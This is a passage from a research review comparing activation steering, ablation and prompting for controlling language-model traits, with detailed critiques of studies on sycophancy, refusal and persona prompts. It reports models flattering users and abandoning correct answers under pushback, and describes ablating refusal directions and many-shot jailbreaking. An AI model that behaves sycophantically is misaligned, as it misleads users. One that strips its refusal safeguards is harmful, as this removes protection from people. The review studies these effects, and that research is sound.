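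SteerBoost also needs a steering vector and the start of a steered answer, so its inputs are early effects of the intervention. They may show that steering has gone wrong by the second token, but not which property of the trait caused the problem.

### Curved and overlapping representations

The simplest geometric explanation for why steering fails is that activations for some traits lie along a curve, so a straight push moves them to where the model's activations rarely fall. For example, suppose the natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Two points a quarter of the way round from each other are 1.41 apart in a straight line and 1.57 apart along the circle. Halfway along the straight line, an activation is only 0.71 from the centre, where no natural activation lies.

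*Curveball Steering* tests for curvature in activations for four traits, including corrigibility and power-seeking. The researchers trained neural networks to compress the activations into a few dimensions and reconstruct them. They then used the networks to estimate, for pairs of points, the length of the shortest path that stays close to real activations, and divided it by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, which indicates curvature, and the typical ratio differed between traits.

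The ratio of path length to straight-line distance is weaker evidence of curvature than it seems. The path length reflects distances between reconstructed activations, while the straight-line distance is measured in the compressed space. If the network only made everything ten times smaller, the ratio would be 10 even for perfectly flat data. The method also deliberately lengthens paths through regions where the networks disagree. Either effect could make the ratio differ between traits.

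Their test on artificial data is more convincing because they controlled the curvature. They placed two groups of points on a sphere and tried to move points from one group to the other, either in a straight line or along a fitted curve. The curved method was consistently better only when curvature was high, and there it strayed from the surface about a third as much as the straight method did. The researchers also report that it outperformed straight steering on real traits in two small models. This suggests that curvature matters for some traits, but four traits are too few to test whether it predicts which ones resist ordinary steering.

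Braun points out that a trait may also need a different change for each input, which a constant vector can't provide. Suppose a model should be more cautious when it is overconfident and more decisive when it hedges needlessly. These changes are roughly opposite, so a single vector for "good calibration", computed by averaging them, would be close to zero. We would expect such a trait to show low directional agreement. Methods that calculate the change from the current activation could handle it, but they have more to estimate and so risk fitting the training examples too closely.

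A third explanation is that concepts overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, so pushing along one will also move others.

They describe the consequences with a cylinder. For a given input, its axis is the ideal change from the current activation to one that produces a fluent answer showing the trait. An actual steering vector is an average over other examples, so it points partly along the axis and partly to the side. The sideways part may reinforce the trait or strengthen competing concepts, depending on its direction, so two vectors at the same angle to the axis can have different effects.

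Gao and colleagues argue that researchers can estimate how large the sideways part is but not whether it will help, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference between activations. For example, the difference (2, 2) could come from one concept that points along the diagonal, or from two concepts that contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2). If they are right, it may be possible to predict a vector's average effect but not its effect on a single input, at least from the difference vectors alone. SteerBoost's success is compatible with this, because it also uses the beginning of the steered model's answer.

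The dimension-counting argument implies that some overlap must exist, but the overlap could be too small to matter. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a model could store far more than 4,096 concepts with little interference between most pairs. The many side effects that Ong and colleagues measured are better evidence that overlap is a practical problem.

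Gao and colleagues report a structure consistent with their hypothesis across 100 concepts and several models, but the hypothesis mainly addresses why the same vector works on some inputs and not others. Explaining why formality responds better than sycophancy would also require a way to measure, before steering, how much each trait overlaps with its competitors.

### Detecting a trait and controlling it

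A direction can be used to detect a trait but still be useless for changing it. Billa trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from activations in Gemma 2 2B. On held-out prompts, they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

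Early layers can contain information that the model has not yet used. Requests about explosives and baking may produce different activations simply because the words differ. In Billa's refusal test, activations in the first three layers separated harmful from harmless requests with 65% to 88% accuracy, but pushing against the refusal direction in those layers did not reduce refusals.

A classifier can also detect a trait by using numbers in the activation that are unrelated to it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The trait adds 1 to the first, and an unrelated feature of the question adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the random amount and reveals the trait perfectly, so the best direction for detection is (1, −1). But the trait changes activations by (1, 0), which is also the difference of means. Steering along (1, −1) would also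 change the second number, with unknown effects on whatever the model uses it for.

The example also shows a weakness of d′ as a predictor. If the random part is large, the two groups overlap heavily along (1, 0) and d′ is low, even though (1, 0) is exactly the change the trait makes.

Using a better detector doesn't solve the problem. Braun also measured separation along directions from two standard classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Both separated the two groups much better than the steering vector did, even for most datasets that steered badly. This was almost inevitable, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Separation along the discriminant direction did not correlate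 significantly with separation along the steering vector. Braun concludes that separation predicts steerability whichever direction is used, but these results only weakly support that.

However, a direction chosen purely for detection can evidently also steer a model. In the ASTEER results of Fan and colleagues, the direction from a linear classifier succeeded in 23% of attempts in Gemma 2 2B and 18% in Llama 3.2 3B, slightly more than the 22% and 16% for the difference of means. In Qwen3 1.7B it succeeded in only 11%, compared with 19% for the difference of means. The two methods used different sets of steering strengths, so small gaps between them mean little.

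## Which traits respond to prompting

Prompting works only if the model can understand the instruction, can carry it out, and has not been trained to resist it. Steering requires a direction inside the model that changes the trait when an experimenter shifts the model's activations along it. A trait can meet only one of these sets of conditions. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points is easy to state and to follow, but hard to express as one vector added at every token.

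*Steer Like the LLM* shows that prompting acts differently from ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token. The study had a prompted model write an answer, then ran the same answer through the model without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations at each token. Because the answer is identical in both runs, the difference is the effect of the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, prompted towards sycophancy, this effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. Other traits and models gave similar results. A prompt asking for three bullet points could therefore act mainly where the model might start a fourth.

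### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and several steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few features from a very large set. These labels tend to describe particular words or tokens and miss more abstract ideas, so the benchmark is a better guide to topics than to traits such as sycophancy.

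For each concept, a language model wrote an instruction to include it, and the researchers put that instruction before an ordinary request. In one example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, the model must refer to programming constructs while explaining how to make a cake. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the original request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. The researchers used separate requests to choose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept and steering method.

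| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained on answers that contain the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The scores are averages over two layers, or over two runs for prompting. Prompting scored 50% higher in the larger model, while the difference of means did not improve. We would expect this if prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, though two models are weak evidence for a trend. Even the higher prompting score, 1.07, is only about half the maximum, so prompting must often have fallen short, but the averages don't show on which concepts.

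The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but it steered poorly. Choosing the autoencoder features that best detected each concept did not improve steering.

Some of the gap may come from the training data. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that steering scores on AxBench differ significantly between concepts from text, code and mathematics. The vectors for mathematical concepts came from answers to mathematics problems, but the test used general requests. The paper suggests that this mismatch hurts methods that need training and leaves prompting unaffected. If so, AxBench underestimates how well some of its concepts can be steered.

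### Attempts to close the gap

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that selecting autoencoder features by their effect on the model's output nearly tripled the features' scores. Even with that gain, they would score only about 0.4 to 0.6 in the larger Gemma model, well below prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to topics using the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On AxBench, the selected features came close to the fine-tuning method LoRA but did not fully match prompting, even though the choice of topics favoured steering. The researchers kept only features that scored well on a proxy for steering ability, then tested prompting on the same topics.

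*Steer Like the LLM* presents the most serious challenge to prompting. It trains a vector to imitate the effect of a prompt, and a small function that sets the vector's strength at each token from the current activation. This method outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona traits. However, it learns from answers written by a prompted model, optionally keeping only the successful ones. It may therefore make control more reliable for traits that prompting sometimes produces, but it has no successful examples to learn from if prompting never produces the trait.

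Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods also favoured prompting for concrete concepts, while Bas and Novak's results varied by category of trait. Jørgensen and Hansen note that comparing prompting with other methods can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to control the model, but it means that prompting's advantage comes partly from this training and should be smaller in a model without it.

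### Traits that start near one end

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts on 32 dimensions of persona, including agreeableness, political views and attitudes to risk. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to abide by certain principles, then listed one or more statements typical of one end of the dimension. The model then answered yes or no to whether it would make other statements about the same trait.

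The index is roughly the change in the model's average position on the dimension, divided by the distance between the two extremes. The table shows the average effect of a single statement on personality traits. The last column adds the two movements to give the distance between the model's positions under opposite prompts.

| Model | Towards the trait | Away from the trait | Share of the scale covered |
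|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

All six models shifted more when prompted away from the traits than when prompted towards them. Miehling and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in steerability, but much of it may only reflect how strongly the models showed the traits before prompting. Suppose a model initially agrees with a trait 80% of the time, and opposite prompts change this to 95% and 20%. The indices are 0.15 and 0.60, although each prompt produced three quarters of the largest shift possible in its direction.

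Llama 3 8B's average starting score must have been between 0.66 and 0.80, because otherwise the scale would not have had room for both shifts. The positive prompts therefore moved it at least 59% of the available distance and the negative prompts at least 83%, which limits how much the model could have resisted. The Granite models' scores under opposite prompts differed by only about a quarter to a third of the scale, so lack of room can't be the main reason they moved so little.

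Adding statements usually strengthened the effect, but sometimes weakened it in Phi-3 medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that training against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, may also make a model less responsive to long lists of principles. This would be a case of a model trained against an instruction, but they did not test this explanation.

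Evidence from seven models counts against using multiple-choice answers to forecast which written views a prompt can produce. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked the models survey questions and then prompted them to write statements supporting each side. They measured success as the final share of statements on the intended side. The models' default survey answers explained only 1.8% of the variation in success, and models were easier to prompt towards the side they had chosen in the survey only 51.5% of the time. Because success was measured by the final share, a model's starting position could still affect how much a prompt changes its statements.

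### Requests that break the usual pattern

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether prompts work less well for unusual combinations of views. Each persona combined a demographic group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. The researchers used American survey data to find opinions that were more or less common in each group, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposing opinions each generated statement supported.

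| Topic | Opinion alone | Opinion common in the group | Opinion uncommon in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Adding a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference, but adding one that usually doesn't lowered success by 6 to 16 percentage points. The models sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical opinion even though the prompt stated the opposite one. How easily a prompt elicits an opinion therefore depends on what else the prompt contains. These are old models, and GPT-3.5, the most steerable of them, already showed almost no drop for race and gender, though on politics it still fell from 100% to 83.5%.

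Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, found a similar problem in rewriting tasks. They asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety or length, and measured all four with fixed formulas instead of a judge. This let them separate two kinds of error. Miscalibration is how far the text overshoots or undershoots the request in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. A side effect is movement at right angles to that direction, as a share of all the movement.

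Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.3 with formality unchanged, and the model raises both by 0.2. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in reading difficulty divided by the 0.3 requested, or 0.33. The total movement is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, so the side effect is the unwanted 0.2 rise in formality divided by 0.28, or 0.71. That is about the median for Llama 3.3 70B, which had the smallest side effects of the models tested. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller.

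Models did worse when asked to combine attributes that seldom go together. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read and more formal, or easier and less formal, the median distance from the goal was 0.404. When they asked for harder but less formal, or easier but more formal, it was 0.535. The other model families gave similar results. As with Liu and colleagues' personas, the models could produce each attribute separately but had trouble combining them.

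Better wording only partly solved the problem. Removing the instruction to change nothing else and adding specific advice on the edit cut Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Picking the best of four attempts by the model gave a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 from a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The poor results were therefore partly a failure to elicit an ability the model already had.

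Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its errors, which almost eliminated the difference in side effects between usual and unusual combinations. They interpret this as better independent control of the two attributes, but the difference shrank mostly because side effects on usual combinations rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Those on unusual combinations barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Where step-by-step prompting helps

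The closest thing to a completed moderator analysis of prompting is *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which studies chain-of-thought prompts. These prompts ask a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Of all 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024, 516 mentioned the method at least twice, and 110 of those compared it with asking for a direct answer. These 110 papers gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Each comparison used the same model and dataset for both prompts. If a paper tried several prompts of either kind, the analysis used the best of that kind.

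The tasks were sorted into 14 categories based on their descriptions, not their results. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points for symbolic reasoning, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Accuracy across these three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%, while accuracy across the others rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The first group started about 11 points lower and so had more room to improve, but that difference is far too small to explain why it gained 11.4 points and the others gained 0.7.

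This is a simple meta-analysis. It doesn't weight results by precision, and it gives no estimate of τ² or prediction interval. The 1,218 comparisons are far from independent, although the researchers reduced this problem by averaging within each paper and category. The conclusion is more convincing because they tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. On 13 datasets that mainly required knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, only 59 of 182 comparisons showed a significant gain after correction for multiple testing, and 26 of those 59 came from two broad knowledge tests that include mathematics.

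The researchers also looked for the pattern within one of these tests, MMLU, to avoid comparing datasets that differ in other ways. As much as 95% of the gain from asking for written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. But asking for written reasoning can itself make an equals sign more likely, so some questions may have entered the mathematical group because of the prompt being tested.

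In a further experiment, models wrote a formal plan for each problem, then solved it directly, step by step, or with an external program. For many models and datasets, the plan alone produced little of the gain. Writing out the steps helped more, and the external program usually did best. Step-by-step prompting therefore seems to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results.

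This finding does not directly apply to traits, because it concerns accuracy on tasks. A model does not need intermediate results to write in a formal tone, and it can reason correctly and still be sycophantic. The finding also does not establish what happens in reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering, because the meta-analysis excluded models fine-tuned for chain of thought. A fair test on reasoning models would have to vary how much they reason, since they may reason even when the prompt does not ask them to.

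### Properties of the prompt

Results also depend on how the prompt is written. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers and blog posts and identifies 21 properties of prompts, such as clarity, politeness and the use of examples. It then counts the papers that support each property for different tasks and models.

The review's coverage is very uneven. Eight papers support better examples for reasoning and question answering, but only one does so for real-world chat. No papers support respect for societal norms or a balance between creativity and accuracy for any task. Safety and personalisation, the areas closest to behavioural traits, share one category with judging and retrieval. Although Do and colleagues call the review a meta-analysis, it is a vote count, so it can't show which property matters most for a given trait. In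 their own reasoning experiments, improving one property often worked better than improving several.

Some apparent gains may have nothing to do with the content of the added text. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) inserted blank space, repetitions, paraphrases or explanations into questions for seven models. To test whether an insertion pushed answers in the right direction, they measured how it changed the model's preference for the correct answer, then created 1,000 random versions of the results by randomly reversing the signs of these changes. A method passed if it corrected more wrong answers than the random versions did without breaking more right ones. Explanations from a stronger model did best, but passed in only 8 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On medical questions, they raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from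 45.7% to 55.0% but still failed the test.

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy, but the same problem could affect studies of traits. Suppose irrelevant text flips a random 20% of a model's yes-or-no answers. A trait the model showed 10% of the time would rise to 26%, and one it showed 90% of the time would fall to 74%. An experimenter could mistake this for evidence that rare traits are easy to increase and common ones easy to reduce. Comparing each prompt with neutral text of the same length would reveal the error, as comparison with random vectors does in steering experiments.

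## Removing a direction: why refusal and sycophancy differ

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a trait, and ablation tests whether it is necessary, so a direction can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose a model has one signal for difficult questions and another for anxious users, each ranging from 0 to 2 along its own direction. If the model hedges whenever either signal exceeds 1, the difficulty direction is sufficient for hedging but not necessary, because adding 2 along it always makes the model hedge, but ablating it doesn't stop the model from hedging with anxious users. If the model hedges only when both signals exceed 1, the difficulty direction is necessary but not sufficient, because ablating it stops all hedging, but adding 2 along it doesn't make the model hedge with calm users.

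### Ablation needs a trait to remove

Asking clarifying questions, the behaviour Jalal-Kamali studied, comes close to passing both tests. Llama 3.3 70B often asked a clarifying question instead of answering when a request conflicted mildly with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. Without steering, it asked one on 40% of 50 test requests, and steering could lower that to 0% or raise it to 86%. Ablating the direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the requests used to compute the direction with those used to test it, ablation cut the number from 23 to 5.

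Ablating a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time. It is a fair control because it disturbed the model without affecting the trait. Steering against the behaviour eliminated it, while ablation did not. Negative steering is still not the better test of necessity, because strong enough steering can outweigh signals from other directions and suppress a trait that doesn't depend on the steered direction.

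This experiment could detect a reduction because the model asked for clarification in more than 40% of its unsteered answers. A trait that appears in only 2 out of 100 unsteered answers is subject to a floor effect, because ablation can lower the count by at most 2, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about half the time.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) encountered this problem in *The Pain Axis*. In each of 25 models, they computed a direction that separates descriptions of pain from controls such as fear, anger and neutral statements. Adding this direction while the models completed neutral sentences ending in "I feel:" produced expressions of distress in all 25, mostly about worthlessness and failure. Removing it did not change the behaviour of 24 of them, even in conversations where the user insulted or manipulated the model.

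Tagliabue and colleagues confirmed that their main ablation method brought the projection to zero, so a failed intervention does not explain the null result. But the models had expressed little distress before ablation. They mostly agreed with the hostile user or recited that AI has no human feelings, which left almost nothing for ablation to remove. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude only that ablation doesn't change this baseline behaviour.

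The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which treated hostile messages as jokes in up to 26 of 100 replies after the pain directions were ablated. It never did so without ablation, or when a fear or random direction was ablated instead. Researchers who count only how often the original trait appears can therefore miss other effects of ablation.

### Refusal and sycophancy in one model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compared refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated the model as a network of connections between its components and looked for circuits, which are sets of connections that carry a particular effect. For each trait, they divided the computation at the chosen direction:

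- Reconstruction is the part before the direction. A reconstruction circuit restores the projection onto the direction after a specified disruption, which helps to show how the model forms the signal.
- Transmission is the part after the direction. A transmission circuit carries the effect of steering to the output.

They call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the effect when every other connection keeps its disrupted value.

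For refusal, both circuits were small, and fewer than 1% of the candidate connections were enough to reconstruct the projection. After an intervention that destroyed the refusal signal, restoring only the projection recovered 94.2% of what was lost (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%). The test measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusal just before it answered, not whether it then wrote a refusal.

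To study sycophancy, the researchers gave the model paired instructions, one to answer sycophantically and the other to do the opposite, and had a judge score the answers. They computed one steering vector from activations in the prompt and another from activations in the answer. On 300 questions, the prompt vector closed 54.5% of the gap between the two kinds of behaviour, the answer vector closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%.

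The answer vector had a larger effect when it was also applied to the prompt. In average scores on 64 questions, a circuit with about 4% of the later connections accounted for nearly all of that effect.

| Intervention | Sycophancy score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.2 |
| Full steering | 38.7 |
| Steering through the transmission circuit only | 39.4 |
| Steering through a random circuit only | 79.7 |
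| Steering with the transmission circuit removed | 80.0 |
| Steering with a random circuit removed | 37.0 |

Reconstruction was much less compact. A connected circuit needed 6.3% of the candidate connections to reproduce the prompt vector's projection faithfully. For the answer vector, the largest circuit tested recovered only 77% of the projection. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that circuit sizes are not directly comparable between targets, so the size difference alone is weak evidence that the model forms the two traits differently.

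A more direct test measured how much of the model's natural sycophancy passes through the answer vector's direction. For each of 64 questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to a stored sycophantic answer and a stored ordinary one. The sycophantic answer's average log-probability per token, minus the ordinary answer's, was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other instruction, a shift of 0.397. They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced parts of its activations with values from the run with the other instruction.

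Replacing only the projection removed 29.7% of the shift and left the preference at about 0.13. Replacing everything except the projection removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. The rest of the shift presumably remained because later layers could still attend to the sycophantic instruction in the prompt. The direction therefore contributes to natural sycophancy, but less than the rest of the activation does.

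Another result suggests that sycophancy depends on more than this direction. Removing 50 influential connections lowered the sycophancy score from 80 to 46, while removing a random set lowered it only to 72. Yet those 50 influential connections accounted for only 8.7% of the difference in projection between the two instructions.

One circuit was necessary but not sufficient for sycophancy. Removing its 9,776 connections lowered the score from 82 to 20, but keeping only those connections gave a score of 27. A circuit had to be about ten times larger to preserve most of the sycophancy by itself.

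The experiments establish less of a difference between refusal and sycophancy than the figures of 94.2% and 29.7% suggest, because the two tests measured different things. For refusal, the researchers damaged connections they had selected for their effect on the projection, then restored the projection, so we would expect the repair to work well. For sycophancy, they measured how much of a natural difference between two instructions the projection carries. A like-for-like comparison would measure how much of the natural difference between refused and accepted requests passes through the refusal direction.

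The replacement test also used the answer vector, which had the smaller effect in the comparison on 300 questions, so a better sycophancy direction might account for more than 29.7%. All the results come from one model that was instructed to be sycophantic, and a model that flatters users without being told to may work differently.

### Is sycophancy several traits?

A possible explanation is that researchers use "sycophancy" for several traits, and no single direction covers all of them. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Of these, 44 studied models that openly give in to a user's factual error, but only 12 covered direct praise of the user's abilities or work, and 11 covered open validation of the user's emotions. In their survey of 106 experts, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether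 softened feedback or a deferential tone counts. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual rebuttals and the least on one about personal advice.

Examples that mix flattery with agreement can produce a vector that mainly represents one of them. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated 175 responses at seven intended levels of sycophancy. Overt flattery rose by about 0.83 points per level on a scale from 0 to 4, but agreement with the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15. Agreement was 1.68 at the mildest sycophantic level but only 0.96 at the two highest levels. A vector computed from the extremes of such a dataset would probably represent flattery much more than agreement.

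Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether agreeing with a wrong claim, agreeing with a right claim and praising the user are separate behaviours inside the model. They used arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly, and had the user claim either the right answer or a wrong one. They then computed a direction for each behaviour. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

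Each vector mainly affected its target behaviour. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B towards agreement with wrong claims changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the other two by about 1 point or less. The effects were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

This separation could explain why sycophancy responds to steering but depends only partly on the steering direction. Suppose agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1). A researcher who mixes the two gets the direction (0.71, 0.71), and adding it increases both behaviours. But if an answer shows only agreement, with activation (2, 0), ablating the mixed direction changes the activation to (1, −1), which halves the agreement signal. If the direction mixed three equally strong perpendicular parts, ablation would remove only a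 third of any part that was active alone.

The 29.7% that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured is consistent with such a mixture, but also with a single trait that requires a different change for each question.

The mixture explanation is not yet established, because a model can have separate directions for two kinds of sycophancy without needing a separate vector for each. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could tell sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions almost perfectly in both models tested. Yet in Gemma 3 12B, vectors made for one kind worked almost as well on the other, changing sycophancy rates by up to 64 and 82 points, compared with 68 and 80 without transfer. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer reduced the largest changes from 22 and 59 points to 11 and 19. The mixture explanation may therefore apply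 to some models and not others.

Refusal may also have several parts. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu cite studies that found multiple refusal directions, and another study that separates recognising harm from refusing. Having several parts therefore can't be enough to make a trait hard to ablate. The difficulty may depend on whether the parts feed into a common signal before the output, as they might in a decision to refuse, or affect the text separately.

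The most useful test would remove the direction for each kind of sycophancy separately. If the mixture is the problem, each kind should depend strongly on its own direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues could not test this on their main questions because the unsteered model agreed with almost none of the wrong claims, which left little sycophancy to reduce. They could still steer each behaviour after removing the directions for the other two, but this tests whether the behaviours are independent, not whether natural sycophancy depends on any of the directions. Their harder test could show the effect of removing a direction, because the unsteered model repeated the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers.

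### A null result for one narrow kind of sycophancy

If mixing several behaviours were the whole problem, a narrowly defined kind of sycophancy should have a clear direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered a trivia question, received a message challenging its answer, and answered again. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one counted as capitulation. This happened in 41.8% of exchanges for Qwen and 43.1% for Llama, so it was common enough to study. Similar challenges led the models to correct only 12.5% and 14.0% of wrong answers.

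They recorded activations just before the second answer and computed a direction as the difference between the mean for exchanges where the model gave in and the mean for exchanges where it held firm. They measured how well this direction detected giving in with AUROC, the probability that a random exchange where the model gave in scores higher along the direction than a random exchange where it held firm. AUROC is about 0.5 for a useless direction and 1 for a perfect one.

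In a pilot with 52 exchanges, the direction for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.81, but the researchers had tested it on the same exchanges they used to compute it. With 1,536 numbers per activation and only 52 exchanges, even a meaningless direction can look accurate on such a test.

Proper cross-validation computes the direction from some questions and tests it on others. All exchanges about a given question must stay in the same group, because they share most of their text. With this method and a larger sample, the best AUROC was 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, well below the 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. Qwen's result was barely above the 0.574 threshold they derived from randomly shuffled labels, and Llama's was below its threshold of 0.581.

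The same method achieved an AUROC of 1.000 in both models when detecting whether a prompt contained any pushback. This rules out a basic fault in the method, but it doesn't show that the method would find a subtle direction, because prompts with pushback are easy to identify by their length and wording. The shuffled labels are more informative, and the researchers estimate that a true AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been clearly distinguishable from chance.

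Aamir and Bin Adil planned to run an ablation only if detection succeeded. It failed, so they never ran one, and their null result doesn't test whether sycophancy depends on the direction. Their requirement that detection come before steering is too strict, because a direction can change a trait even if unrelated variation makes it a poor detector. Still, the result counts against the idea that defining sycophancy more narrowly is enough to reveal a usable direction.

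### Attention heads and larger models

A usable direction may exist elsewhere in the model. Each attention layer contains several heads, which separately bring in information from earlier tokens. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of capitulation in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained linear classifiers on different parts of each model and steered along the resulting directions. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

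| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Steering attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The evidence for attention heads is good in Llama but weak in Gemma. Judging from the percentages, the test set had about 164 questions, and each model initially answered about half of them correctly. Gemma's improvement is therefore from 35 changed answers to 31, which could easily be chance. Llama's improvement, from 44 to 21, is much larger, although the random direction lowered its rate of changed answers by about a third as much.

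The null result does not necessarily conflict with Genadi and colleagues' detection of capitulation in Gemma's residual stream with 99.6% accuracy. Their examples include the model's second answer, so their classifier may partly have recognised phrases such as "You are absolutely right". Aamir and Bin Adil recorded activations before the model had written any of that answer, so they had the harder task of predicting that it would give in.

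Larger models may also represent capitulation more clearly. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions in models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, though they too measured activations after the answer. Jalal-Kamali could predict from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations, before it began its response, whether it would ask a clarifying question, with a cross-validated accuracy of 87%. Activations from a 1-billion-parameter model that had produced none of the responses still gave 72%, so much of that prediction came from the prompt. The 15-point difference suggests that a large model can hold additional information about what it is about to do. None of these studies applied Aamir and Bin Adil's test to a larger model, so it is unknown whether this extends to capitulation.

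### Different pushback for different models

Aamir and Bin Adil also found that the most effective kind of pushback differed between their two models. They used four fixed messages: simple doubt ("Are you sure?"), a claim that other people disagree, a claim of expertise, and an emotional appeal from a user upset by the answer. They separately counted cases in which a model dropped its correct answer without giving another.

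| Pushback | Qwen: changed to a wrong answer | Qwen: gave no new answer | Llama: changed to a wrong answer | Llama: gave no new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple doubt | 49.7% | 2.5% | 37.8% | 14.6% |
| Other people disagree | 42.1% | 1.3% | 45.1% | 3.7% |
| Claimed expertise | 37.7% | 1.9% | 37.2% | 7.3% |
| Emotional appeal | 37.7% | 0.0% | 52.4% | 7.3% |

Qwen switched to a wrong answer on 32 questions after simple doubt but not after the emotional appeal, and on 13 after the emotional appeal but not after simple doubt. For Llama, the counts were 8 and 32, respectively. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

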